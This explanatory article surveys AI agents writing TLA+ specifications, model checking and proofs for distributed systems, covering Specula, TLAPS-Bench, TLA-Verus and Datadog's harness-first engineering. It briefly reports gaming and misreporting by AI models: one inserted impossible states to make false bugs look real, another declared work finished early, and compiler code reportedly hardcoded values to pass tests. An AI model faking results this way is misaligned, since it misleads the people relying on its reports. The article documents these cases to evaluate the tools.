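Specula found 249 bugs in the 48 systems. Of these bugs, 207 were new and 42 were known but not yet fixed. Model checking revealed 200 of the 249, and the agents noticed the others while reading the code and writing the models. When TLC searched breadth-first, half of the counterexamples had nine steps or fewer, and most were much shorter than the 35-step failure in DynamoDB.

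Specula found two bugs in libgomp, the library that the GCC compiler uses to run programs on several threads. Libgomp's developers had asked the researchers to check a new, faster barrier, and Specula found a bug in it that could stop some threads while others carried on. The second bug was a deadlock in an existing barrier, which had gone unnoticed for about five years. It happens when a thread wakes up because there is work to do but goes back to sleep because nothing has marked the work as waiting. The check took about six hours of computing and an hour and a half of human review.

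The researchers reported 89 of the 249 bugs to developers, who confirmed 68 and fixed 24. These confirmations and fixes are the strongest results because they don't depend on the researchers' own judgement. But four projects account for 46 of the 68 confirmations, and one of the four, Autobahn, is research software. Developers confirmed none of the 15 bugs in MongoDB.

Cheng and colleagues write that Specula reported no false positives because it reproduced every bug. Their detailed figures cover the 14 systems they checked with its latest version. Specula reproduced all 136 violations in those systems, including two with no serious effect. Reproducing a violation shows that the code can reach a state the invariant prohibits, but that state is a bug only if the invariant is correct. Developers can judge whether it is, but so far they have seen only about a third of the bugs.

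### Cost and comparison with simpler agents

Checking a system cost between $19 and $168 in language model fees, with a median of $57, and took a median of 3.7 hours. At the salary in the earlier break-even example, $57 would pay an engineer for less than half an hour. These fees don't cover the time people spend reviewing the results.

The researchers also compared Specula with Claude Code on its own and with Claude Code plus the official TLA+ tools. All three used Claude Opus 4.8 to check parts of five systems:

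| | Claude Code | With TLA+ tools | Specula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found | 2 | 3 | 62 |
| False alarms | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Score on SysMoBench's phases | 81% | 82% | 100% |
| Average cost, lowest and highest system | $2–$6 | $3–$16 | $29–$168 |

The TLA+ tools alone hardly helped, which suggests that notation was no longer the language model's main difficulty and that it needed feedback from the running system. But the comparison doesn't show how much each part of Specula contributes, because the researchers did not remove the parts one at a time. Specula also spent up to 37 times as much as Claude Code alone. Some of its advantage may come from working longer, and a comparison with equal budgets would show how much.

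Extra spending cannot make up for a weak language model, though. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Specula took slightly longer and cost 61% as much, but found only 10 of the 62 bugs. With Claude Haiku 4.5 it found none, often because the agent declared the work finished too early. Sonnet also broke the rules when it tried to reproduce violations, in six cases inserting impossible states into the running system to make a false bug look real. The researchers did not see Opus 4.8 do this under the same instructions.

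### Three reports from engineers

Engineers outside these research projects have also tried AI-written specifications. They report on their own work without a comparison group, so their reports show what can happen but not how often.

Cheng Huang reported in 2025 that AI had written a TLA+ specification from the code of Azure Storage, Microsoft's cloud storage service, and that this had exposed a race condition. In September 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic reported that this kind of work had led to 16 fixes to the Claude Agent SDK, the company's toolkit for building agents.

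Wayne's trials in 2025, which he described in Computer Things, had mixed results. The agent was good at turning a precise description of a property into TLA+, a task beginners often find difficult. It often wrote configuration files in the wrong syntax, but corrected them after seeing the error messages.

The agent was less reliable at proposing repairs for the bugs TLC found. Some repairs were sensible, but others could not work in a real system. When two processes interfered with each other, the agent often suggested accepting the race condition. For the DNS system, this would mean deleting `NeverEmpty` and leaving customers with an empty record. Someone who understands the system still has to review the agent's repairs.

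### Finding bugs and ruling them out

Specula can find real bugs with imperfect specifications because a bug needs only one example. Suppose C is the set of behaviours that the code can produce, S is the set that the model allows, and B is the set of bad behaviours. Finding a bug requires a single behaviour that belongs to all three sets:

S ∩ C ∩ B ≠ ∅

Running the code shows whether a behaviour that TLC finds is possible, even if the specification is poor. If the model allows something that the code cannot do, TLC may report a false bug, but the agent will fail to reproduce it. If the model leaves something out, the agent misses some bugs but can still find others.

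Showing that no bugs remain means showing that the code has no bad behaviours at all, or C ∩ B = ∅. A complete search by TLC shows only that the model has none, or S ∩ B = ∅. The conclusion carries over to the code only if the model allows everything that the code can do:

C ⊆ S

Logs can disprove this condition but can't prove it, because they cover only some of the code's behaviours. Specula deliberately violates it in its scenario models, for example by switching off crashes. B must also be complete, since a search can't find a kind of failure that no invariant describes. More than 99% of Specula's invariants concern safety, so it checks little about liveness beyond deadlocks.

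A run that finds no bugs can be weak evidence that a system has none. With Sonnet 4.6, Specula found no bugs in MongoDB or in sofa-jraft, a Raft library written in Java. With Opus 4.8, it found 15 in MongoDB and 10 in sofa-jraft.

A search that finds some bugs can miss others. Antithesis described three bugs in HashiCorp's Raft library. Specula found another, in which a leader can keep sending heartbeats after its disk stalls, so the other servers never elect a replacement and the cluster stops committing entries.

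## Can AI prove that a distributed design is correct?

Even a complete search by TLC covers only the number of servers, messages and other parts that the engineer chose for the model, whereas a proof can cover any number of them. Hardly anyone used to write proofs for distributed designs, but language models can now write many of them. In a November 2026 test on difficult TLA+ specifications, the two best language models together proved 35 of 70 properties. They did worse on systems in commercial use, such as etcd and ZooKeeper, where they proved 8 of 35 properties.

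In *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, Helwer writes that engineers used to choose between proving a design correct, which took a lot of effort, and model checking it, which took about a fifth of that effort and gave perhaps 80% of the confidence. Nearly everyone chose model checking.

Helwer thinks this calculation may no longer hold, because proofs about systems need many tedious steps but little deep mathematics. People can now pay for a decent chance of getting a proof that a computer can check, even if nobody can follow it. Demirbas had always avoided TLAPS as too difficult, and was amazed to see Claude write proofs in it in the summer of 2026 (*TLAPS-Bench*, Metadata, 2026). That post, on Demirbas's own blog, introduces a benchmark of the same name that Demirbas helped to create.

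### Why "one leader per term" is not enough

The hardest part of such a proof is usually finding an inductive invariant. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TLAPS-Bench*, explain this with a simplified model of etcd's Raft library. Each server is a follower, a candidate or a leader and has a current term, and `votesGranted[i]` is the set of servers whose votes server i holds. The property to prove is that two leaders in the same term must be the same server:

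```
LeaderUniqueness == \A i, j \in Server :
  (state[i] = Leader /\ state[j] = Leader /\ currentTerm[i] = currentTerm[j]) => i = j
```

Here `\A` means "for all". To prove an invariant without listing states, one shows that it is true at the start and that every step preserves it. `LeaderUniqueness` is true at the start, when every server is a follower. But consider this state of a three-server cluster:

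| Server | State | Term | Holds votes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | leader | 5 | 1 and 3 |
| 2 | candidate | 5 | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | follower | 5 | nobody |

There is only one leader, so `LeaderUniqueness` holds. But server 2 has a majority and can become leader in the next step, which would give term 5 two leaders. Raft can never reach this state, because server 3 has voted twice in the same term, which Raft forbids. But `LeaderUniqueness` doesn't exclude the state, and the proof has to work for every state that satisfies the invariant, including those the system can't reach.

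The solution is to prove something stronger. The new invariant, `Inv`, adds two facts about voting:

- Every leader holds votes from a majority.
- Each server votes for at most one candidate per term.

The second fact excludes the state in the table. Without the first fact, the invariant would still allow a leader with no votes, and another server could then win the same term by the normal rules.

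The proof now has three parts:

1. Init ⇒ Inv
2. Inv ∧ [Next]_vars ⇒ Inv'
3. Inv ⇒ LeaderUniqueness

The first part is easy because no server has voted at the start. The second requires a separate argument for each action, such as starting an election, voting or becoming leader. The third uses the fact that any two majorities share at least one server. If a term had two leaders, that shared server would have voted for both, but a server votes for only one candidate per term, so there can be only one leader. This argument works for any number of servers.

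### What TLAPS does with the proof

In TLAPS, the outline looks like this, with the proofs of the three lemmas left out:

```
LEMMA Start  == Init => Inv
LEMMA Step   == Inv /\ [Next]_vars => Inv'
LEMMA Unique == Inv => LeaderUniqueness

THEOREM Spec => []LeaderUniqueness
  BY Start, Step, Unique, PTL DEF Spec
```

`BY` lists the facts that justify a step, and `DEF` lists the definitions to use. The proof's writer has to supply the argument. TLAPS turns each step into small logical claims, called proof obligations, and sends them to other programs. Solvers such as Z3 handle sets, functions and arithmetic, and the proof assistant Isabelle can handle obligations better suited to it. `PTL` sends an obligation to LS4, a solver for temporal logic, which here proves that a statement is always true if it is true at the start and every step preserves it.

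If an obligation is too big for the solver to prove, the author has to split the step into smaller ones. Most of the work in writing a proof is therefore finding the invariant and choosing the steps.

The proof is harder for the full etcd model than for the simplified version, because a vote can be in a message that hasn't arrived yet and a server can crash and restart. In its accepted proof, the language model GPT-6 Astra represented each vote, wherever it was, as a ballot naming the voter, the term and the candidate. The proof's invariant requires all of a voter's ballots for one term to name the same candidate. For votes already sent, the invariant relies on what the voter has stored permanently, so it still holds after a crash.

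### Using model checkers to reject bad invariants

When a solver fails on a step, it is often unclear whether the claim is false or just needs a more detailed proof. An agent could spend hours trying to prove a false invariant. Cheng and colleagues therefore give their agents TLC and Apalache as well as TLAPS, with instructions for testing each part of the proof on a small instance first.

The test of the second part is the most informative. The model checker starts from any state that satisfies the proposed invariant, instead of from the real starting states, and takes one step. If the agent proposed `LeaderUniqueness` alone, the checker could return the state in the table above. The agent could then see that server 3 had voted twice and add the missing rule about votes.

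Even a small system can have a huge number of states that satisfy an invariant, so the agent has to limit terms and other values to a narrow range. TLC can also test a random sample of states, but finding no violation in a sample is not a proof. The benchmark counts only proofs that TLAPS accepts.

### What the agents proved

TLAPS-Bench contains 265 properties from 95 specifications. Cheng and colleagues set aside 195 of them, mostly because agents had already proved them. These include properties of Paxos and of Byzantine Paxos, which still works when some servers send false information. Others come from specifications that had no earlier proof, such as three models of write-ahead logs, in which databases record changes before applying them.

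The researchers then tested four OpenAI models on the remaining 70 properties, from 12 specifications. The agents received the model and the property but no hints about the invariant. They had three attempts at each specification, and the benchmark's safeguards rejected proofs that added assumptions or tampered with the checker. These are the results at the highest reasoning setting:

| Language model | Properties proved, out of 70 | Cost of all three attempts |
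|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31 | $329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 | $1,086 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15 | $5,602 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 | $31 |

Sol cost about $11 per property proved, including failed attempts. At its lowest setting, it still proved 25 properties for $98. Neither figure includes the time people spent preparing the specifications.

The results vary greatly between systems:

| Specification | Properties | Sol | Astra |
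|---|---|---|---|
| FLASH (keeps processors' memory consistent) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| OpenAddressing (hash table) | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| PirateShip (consensus) | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| etcd Raft | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| HashiCorp Raft | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| CCF | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ivy TLB (keeps processors' address tables consistent) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ZooKeeper protocol | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| ZooKeeper implementation | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| MongoDB transactions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
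| Cahill's method for database transactions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wildfire (keeps processors' memory consistent) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

FLASH alone accounts for nearly half of Sol's successes. Without it, Sol proved 16 of 55 properties, or 29%.

For etcd, Sol proved that each term has at most one leader and that logs match up to any entry they share. It could not prove that the servers' committed entries agree or that committed entries survive, the guarantees a database built on etcd needs most. For HashiCorp's library, none of the language models proved even that each term has at most one leader.

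### Where the agents got stuck

Cheng and colleagues classified 1,455 failures as incomplete proofs. In these, the agent either did not find a strong enough invariant or proved useful lemmas but never used them to prove the property. In another 537 attempts, the agent gave the entire property to a solver without dividing it up, often after its own proof had stalled. Syntax errors and similar mistakes were rare, particularly among the stronger language models.

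Astra came close to proving Cahill's method correct but failed. The method is supposed to make concurrent database transactions give the same result as if they had run one after another. Astra found a way to rank transactions so that each one ranks above those it depends on, which rules out circular dependencies. It proved that its invariant was true at the start and implied the desired result. It still had to prove that every step preserves the invariant, but it sent this to a solver as a single problem and kept resubmitting it after it failed.

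Astra had tested this invariant with TLC, but only on states reachable from the real starting states. The invariant passed, which suggests that it is true in small cases but doesn't show that it is inductive, since `LeaderUniqueness` would pass the same test.

ZooKeeper shows how much a good invariant matters. In the specification of its protocol, a server with an outdated log copies the leader's whole log. The specification of its implementation describes three ways to update the log: sending the missing entries, removing conflicting ones and transferring a snapshot. Terra tried to prove two properties about leadership in the implementation by collecting invariants about transactions, queued messages and synchronisation. It wrote about 13,000 lines of intermediate proofs and used up its budget without proving either property.

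Astra proved both. It treated recorded votes and acknowledgements still in transit as claims of support for a leader, and showed that each action preserved these claims. This let it ignore most details of how servers update their logs. Its three attempts at the ZooKeeper implementation cost $146, compared with $587 for Terra's.

No language model made much progress on Wildfire, which Lamport and others published as a challenge in 2001 with a deliberately inserted bug. Cheng and colleagues found the bug by model checking, repaired the specification and asked the agents to prove that the repaired version refines the memory model of the Alpha processors. The proof requires matching every read with the write that supplied its value, then putting all the operations in an order that the memory model permits. Sol proved only the case in which no processor makes any request. The whole difficulty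 is in the case with requests, which remained unproved.

Cheng and colleagues expect agents to prove larger systems in layers. An agent would prove a property of a simpler design and then show that the detailed model refines it. Metadata's *Composition and Modular Verification of TLA+ specs* (2026) makes a similar case for dividing a specification into components. Demirbas thinks language models and TLAPS are changing what is practical, although the standard advice is to avoid dividing specifications because it is difficult.

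### Errors that came to light on the way

While preparing the benchmark, Cheng and colleagues found 46 problems in the specifications, even though most of the specifications had already been heavily model checked. Thirty-five of the problems now have fixes.

One was in MongoDB's model of distributed transactions. A transaction could start at two routers that used different read timestamps, so it could see data from two different moments. Model checking could not have found this because MongoDB's setup had only one router, whereas a proof covers any number of routers unless its author limits it.

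Another was in the model of SlateDB's write-ahead log, where Astra found a 58-step counterexample. A writer is delayed, like Kleppmann's stalled client, and before it resumes, a clean-up deletes an old log entry. The writer then puts a marker in the empty position. Another writer, which is still rebuilding the data from an older snapshot, skips the marker and never recovers the deleted entry. Cheng and colleagues reported this to the model's maintainers but had received no reply. After they added a check to the model, Astra proved all four properties.

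Specula had generated the etcd and HashiCorp models from code, and both contained mistakes. In the HashiCorp model, a follower confirmed its whole log instead of only the part that matched the leader's, although the real code is correct here. The etcd model had a mistake in a property, which required a leader to have every committed entry created in an earlier term. But Raft can commit an entry long after its creation, and a server that led in between may not have it. The correct property compares the leader's term with the term in which the entry was committed. An agent found a 47-step counterexample to the original property, which therefore could not be proved.

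### Antithesis's proofs of two Raft libraries

Antithesis had more success with the same two libraries. In November 2026, Rohan Padhye and Hillel Wayne, who now works for Antithesis, announced proofs about new models of etcd's and HashiCorp's Raft code. The proofs establish three safety properties of both models:

- Each term has at most one leader.
- Every later leader has all committed entries.
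- Servers never execute different commands at the same position in the log.

In the HashiCorp run described earlier, one server had broken the last of these rules at the 244th command.

Claude Fable 5.2 wrote the models from the code. Padhye and Wayne then alternated between searching each model with a model checker, running the real library in Antithesis's simulator, and trying to prove the properties. They used trace validation to compare the runs with the model. Each activity exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the model, and they corrected both until the proof succeeded and the model allowed every test run.

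The work still needed people who understood Raft. Padhye and Wayne decided which features to model and which scenarios to search, and reviewed the safety properties the AI wrote. They also had to refine the generated models once by hand.

The models include features missing from Raft's original specification, such as snapshots and planned handovers of leadership. Two of the HashiCorp bugs that Lim reported involved these features. The etcd model also covers changes in cluster membership, where etcd deliberately departs from the Raft paper. It includes etcd's method for answering reads and its option to write to disk in the background as well. The HashiCorp model omits all three.

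The proofs apply to the designs after Padhye and Wayne added the needed fixes and workarounds, so they don't show that an unpatched copy of either library is safe. They also establish only safety, so they can't rule out bugs that stop servers from making progress. Two of the three bugs that Lim described in HashiCorp's library were of that kind. The evidence that the code matches the model still comes from the test runs.

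Antithesis proved one leader per term for HashiCorp's library, while every language model in TLAPS-Bench failed. The two projects used different models of the library. The benchmark's agents had to use Specula's model as given, and it was designed to match logs. Padhye and Wayne could keep changing theirs until the property was provable. They also had expert guidance and used a language model that the benchmark did not test, so the two results don't show which advantage mattered most. Still, teams that want a proof should probably plan for one when they choose what the model includes.

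Antithesis has published the models and proofs, so other people can check them.

### Moving the proof into Verus

Another approach is to translate TLA+ into Verus, the tool that checks proofs about Rust programs. In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) collected 16,459 pairs, each with a specification and one property. The pairs came from only 2,734 TLA+ modules on GitHub, according to Metadata's *TLA-Verus* (2026), because most modules state several properties.

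Verus has no built-in idea of "always" or "eventually", so the researchers used a library from an earlier project called Anvil. It represents a behaviour as a function from step numbers to states:

behaviour: ℕ → State

"Always P" then means that P is true at every step number from now on, and "eventually P" means that P is true at one or more of them.

The researchers translated the pairs in two ways. A program with fixed rules produced 5,160 usable tasks, and Anthropic's Opus proved 3,094 of them, or 60%. Proofs cost about $2 each. A second translator, based on a language model, produced 12,352 usable tasks. The researchers tested Opus on 500 of these, all chosen from problems it had already solved in the first translation, and it proved 492.

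Liveness properties were the hardest category, with Opus proving 304 of 809, or 38%, compared with 64% of other properties. The researchers can't reliably tell whether an unproved property is false or just hard to prove, so a perfect score may be impossible.

They also chose 40 tasks to compare eleven language models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro solved all 40, while the weakest model solved none. The best scores are much higher than those on TLAPS-Bench, but the researchers included only tasks with a known proof, whereas TLAPS-Bench removed tasks that agents had already solved. Many of the properties on GitHub are also simple. More than four fifths of the 5,160 tasks concern ordinary invariants, including checks that each variable has the right type of value.

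### TLA+ or Verus?

One of the two reasons Strelbytska and colleagues give for leaving TLA+ is that TLAPS cannot provide satisfactory proofs of arbitrary temporal properties. Cheng and colleagues call this claim incorrect, and Demirbas agrees with them.

The results for FLASH support the critics. Eight of its properties concern liveness, for example that a waiting message eventually gets delivered. The TLAPS proof of this one has three main steps:

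1. While the message is waiting, the action that delivers it is possible.
2. If that action happens, the message is no longer waiting.
3. By the fairness assumption, an action that stays possible eventually happens.

Sol and Astra both proved all eight properties in TLAPS. But Demirbas concedes that TLAPS is weak at reasoning about whether an action is possible, which is the first step in proving liveness. The only other liveness property among the 70 tested, in Ivy TLB, requires that no processor waits forever, and no language model proved it. Astra, at its highest setting, got stuck trying to show that the necessary actions were possible. These results show that TLAPS can prove liveness, but Strelbytska and colleagues are right that liveness is harder to prove in TLAPS than safety. Their own results show the same for Verus. Neither paper compares the two tools on the same properties.

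Their other reason is that a TLA+ model can drift from the code. Verus can keep the specification, proof and Rust program together, and Anvil has used it to prove liveness for working controllers in Kubernetes, a system that manages programs on clusters of machines. But TLA-Verus contains no executable code, and Strelbytska and colleagues leave connecting it to real programs for later work. Demirbas doubts that even a language model could automatically generate a distributed system's code from such a specification.

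Translation can also introduce mistakes. Nobody has proved that the Verus version of a specification means the same as the TLA+ original, so a mistranslation could lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

Staying in TLA+ avoids this. It also lets an agent look for a counterexample before it attempts a proof, because TLC and Apalache can read the same file as TLAPS. When a proof fails, Verus identifies the failed claim but gives no counterexample, so Strelbytska and colleagues use a second language model to review the work and suggest what went wrong. Refinement is also simpler in TLA+ because it is an ordinary implication between two formulas, whereas in Verus someone has to build support for it.

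Both sides have a stake in the answer. Demirbas helped to create TLAPS-Bench, and Reasonable, the company behind TLA-Verus, trains AI models for proofs of this kind. If a team already has a TLA+ model and wants to prove the design correct, translating the model into Verus currently adds a risk for little benefit. Verus is more attractive for a new Rust component if the team also intends to prove its code correct.

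## How can a specification check code that an AI writes?

Padhye and Wayne worked on Raft libraries that people had already written. When an agent writes new code, a team can settle the specification first and reject any code that doesn't meet it.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, makes a similar case. Both rely on three premises:

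1. AI produces more code than people can review.
2. A small program that checks proofs can reject bad work, whoever or whatever produced it.
3. AI makes specifications and proofs much cheaper.

Leonardo de Moura created Lean and recommends it for this purpose, so he has a stake in the argument. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) adds the commercial reason that if programs become very quick to write, all further gains will have to come from making sure they are correct.

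### More code than people can review

De Moura gives as one example a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for less than $20,000. An engineer who reviewed 300 lines an hour would need about eight working weeks to read it once. Ammann (2026) writes in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA that agents can now produce more software in an hour than teams used to write in months, and that the ability to check it has not kept pace.

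This premise is convincing, but it doesn't by itself lead to formal specifications, because a team could ask another language model to review the code. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, which are places where a program breaks the unwritten rules it is supposed to follow. The simplest ways worked best. According to *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026), the two best were plain code review by an agent and informal proof, in which the model tries to argue that the program is correct and treats each failure as a sign of a bug.

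A review of this kind can find many bugs, but it can't establish that none remain. That is the job of the second premise.

### A checker that need not trust the author

The idea behind the second premise goes back to George Necula's 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code*. Necula wanted a computer to run programs from strangers safely, such as a small filter that sorts network packets inside an operating system. The method has four steps:

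1. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for example which parts of memory a program may read and write.
2. The stranger sends a program together with a proof that it follows the policy.
3. The owner's computer works out from the program itself what the proof has to show.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof shows exactly this, and the program runs.

The owner has to trust the policy and the tools used in steps 3 and 4, but not the stranger. If somebody alters the program in transit, either the proof no longer matches it or the altered program is still safe. The stranger also does the hard work, because finding a proof can take a long time while checking one is mechanical.

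In Kleppmann's version, a language model replaces the stranger. It doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. Kleppmann and de Moura also want to prove that a program does what it is meant to do, which is much more than Necula's safety policies require.

Lean's proof checker, called its kernel, is a few thousand lines of code. Slides from Lean (2026) list several independently written kernels, in C++, Rust and Lean itself. If two of them disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug.

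A running program depends on more than the kernel, though, as *lean-zip* shows. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean. Claude's version passed zlib's own tests. Claude then proved that decompressing the compressed data returns the original, at every compression level, for any data smaller than 1 GiB. Claude chose the size limit to complete the proof; compression doesn't require it. The theorem would also hold for a program that never made data smaller, so zlib's tests still matter.

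kirancodes later removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip and had a Claude agent attack the rest with fuzzers and memory-checking tools over a weekend. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs, and the error affected every version of Lean so far. It also found a flaw in lean-zip's archive parser that an attacker could use to put the program out of action. Nobody had verified the parser. Fonseca and colleagues had seen the same pattern in IronFleet and Verdi, where most of the bugs were in unproved code around the proved part.

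One remedy is to prove properties of the machine code, so that nobody has to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a whole Linux process, including the standard C library inside the program. People must instead trust a mathematical description of the processor and the operating system.

### How much cheaper proofs have become

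Kleppmann uses seL4, an operating-system kernel, to show how much work a proof used to take. In 2009 the kernel had 8,700 lines of C. Proving it correct took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a day's work for each line of C.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported proofs about compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked on them with Theorem, a company that specialises in verification. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each fuzz test has an entry point, which passes arbitrary bytes to the library, and a simple idea of success, which is that nothing breaks. The researchers turned this into a statement to prove:

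*For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.*

Claude proved in a few weeks that 239 fuzz-test entry points do not crash, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. The proofs assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on models of a RISC-V processor and Linux.

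OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof in total, with roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat. It prepared fixes, so some of the proofs apply only to the repaired versions.

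The comparison with seL4 makes the new work look stronger than it is, because "never crashes" is a much weaker property than "correct". A compression library that always returned an empty file could pass. But people had already written the fuzz tests, so the researchers got 239 properties without working out what each library is for.

DeepMind's result is closer to a proof of purpose. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app. Their system has four parts:

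- One agent writes specifications in Lean under human guidance.
- A mathematical description defines what each machine instruction does.
- A team of other agents writes proofs without help.
- Lean's kernel accepts a proof only if it establishes the approved specification.

The properties include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof about the unmodified machine code.

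Nobody has to read those lines, but people do have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that the proofs depend on. Reading them at 300 lines an hour would take more than two working weeks. Checking by proof therefore saves reviewers time only when the specification is much shorter than the code, or when many proofs can share parts of it, such as the description of a processor.

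AI has probably reduced the work of writing specifications less than the work of writing proofs. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in CLEVER, a Lean benchmark. But those problems are self-contained programming tasks, and language models did far worse when asked to specify distributed systems in TLA+.

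Verification still involves experts. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes Claude Code completing many complex proof steps alone but needing an expert as "project manager". Leip's team also combined language models with expert guidance. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifying and modelling. They work for a company that sells formal verification, but the results from Anthropic and DeepMind also suggest this.

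### One feature, three arrangements

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that AI has made formal verification mainstream but takes little comfort from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people mean so many different things by it. In practice, a team can use a specification to check an agent's code in at least three ways:

| Arrangement | People write or approve | The agent writes | What a pass establishes |
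|---|---|---|---|
| Check the design first | A model and its properties | Code that logs its steps | The design has no violation at the sizes checked, and the logged runs agree with it |
| Work against a harness | Properties, simulator and tests | Code, rewritten until it passes | The runs tried so far show no violation |
| Deliver code with a proof | The statement to prove | Code and proof | Every run of the proved code has the property, if the proof's assumptions hold |

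An invented example shows the differences. A store keeps its data on three servers that use Raft, and its owners want to add a counter. A client sends a request to add 1. If the answer is lost, the client sends the same request again, and the counter must not go up twice. The obvious design gives each request its own number, and the leader keeps a list of the numbers it has already handled.

### Checking the design before the agent writes code

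In this arrangement, an engineer writes a small model of the feature, or has a language model draft it, and runs TLC before any code exists. The main action could be this:

```
Execute(s, r) == /\ s = leader /\ r \notin seen[s]
                 /\ count' = count + 1
                 /\ done' = done \cup {r}
                 /\ seen' = [seen EXCEPT ![s] = seen[s] \cup {r}]
                 /\ UNCHANGED leader

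AtMostOnce == count = Cardinality(done)
```

`count` is the counter, which Raft copies to every server, and `seen[s]` contains the request numbers stored on server `s`. The variable `done` exists only in the model and contains every request that any server has executed. `Cardinality` gives the number of members in a set. Another action lets a different server become leader. Retries need no separate action because a request can arrive again at any time.

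TLC would find a counterexample with three steps. Server 1 executes request 7, server 2 becomes leader, and server 2 executes request 7 again. The counter is now 2 after only one request, because server 2 inherited the counter but not server 1's record of executed requests.

The fix is to store each request's number with the request in Raft's log. Every server then builds the same list and skips any request it has already executed. In the model, `seen` becomes a single set that all servers share, and the invariant holds.

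The agent now receives the repaired model and writes the code, including statements that log each step. Trace validation compares the logs with the model. Suppose the agent also writes snapshot code that saves the counter but not the list of request numbers. If a server restores such a snapshot and then executes a retry of request 7, the log shows the same request raising the counter twice, and TLC rejects the log. But if no test restores a snapshot and then resends an old request, trace validation will not catch the bug.

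Checking the design also makes sense for code that people write. Anthropic's *How Datadog built a “universal machine tool” for Claude Code* describes Courier, a distributed queue that Datadog's engineers spent a year building by hand and introduced in 2024. They used formal models and simulation, with more rigour where a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo. One engineer recalled that building the parts had been easy compared with making their interactions testable.

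### Working against a harness

Datadog later put agents into a similar process. *Closing the verification loop* (Keles, 2026) gives Datadog's account of "harness-first engineering", in which people stop reading every line of an agent's code and put the effort into automated checks. The agent writes code, and the harness tests it within seconds. Production data then shows whether the code works in practice. If something is wrong, the engineers improve the harness and the agent tries again.

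Datadog used this method to build redis-rust, a Rust version of the Redis key-value store, and a second system called Helix. Personal notes on the project, *Lessons from Datadog's agent harness engineering*, explain where the specification comes in:

1. Engineers record each design decision in prose, together with the invariants it must preserve.
2. AI translates the prose into a TLA+ specification.
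3. The specification feeds the other checks, which are deterministic simulation, the Rust checking tools Stateright and Kani, and monitoring of the running system.

For the counter, the harness would run all three servers in a simulator that loses answers, stops leaders and repeats requests. After every step, it would compare the counter with the number of different requests executed. If they differ, the agent can replay the run, change the code and start again. Unlike TLC, the simulator executes the real code, including its snapshot code. But a run exposes the snapshot bug only if it happens to restore a snapshot before an old request arrives again.

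An agent that keeps trying until a test passes may also write code that does only what the test checks. De Moura says that Anthropic's C compiler contains fixed values only to pass its test suite. With the counter, an agent could save memory by writing code that remembers only the last ten requests. This code would pass every time if the simulator never repeated an older request. The agent should therefore be unable to edit the harness, and the engineers should keep changing what the simulator tries.

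Datadog has since fully automated one kind of work, making programs faster. In BitsEvolve, which the company built in September 2025, several language models propose faster versions of a program, and the system selects among them using benchmarks, tests and production data. In the second part of its account, Datadog describes fully autonomous optimisation and calls the goal "proof carrying code". Simulation and tests alone don't produce proof-carrying code in Necula's sense, because they cover only the runs that somebody tried.

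Even without a proof, a formal model is useful in such a loop. Tolmach and Klaus point out that it can supply the correct results to compare against in fuzzing and regression tests.

### Delivering the code with a proof

A talk published by FAR.AI, *Provably Safe AI*, calls the third arrangement "vericoding". A person writes down what the program must do, and AI produces both the program and a proof that it does so. In Dafny, the heart of the counter could look like this:

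```
datatype Store = Store(count: nat, seen: set<nat>)

function Execute(s: Store, id: nat): Store {
  if id in s.seen then s
  else Store(s.count + 1, s.seen + {id})
}

lemma AtMostOnce(s: Store, id: nat)
  requires s.count == |s.seen|
  ensures Execute(s, id).count == |Execute(s, id).seen|
{}
```

The person writes the `requires` and `ensures` lines, which state that if the counter equals the number of remembered requests before a step, it still does afterwards. The agent writes `Execute` and the proof. The proof is the empty pair of braces at the end, because the solver can verify something this simple without hints.

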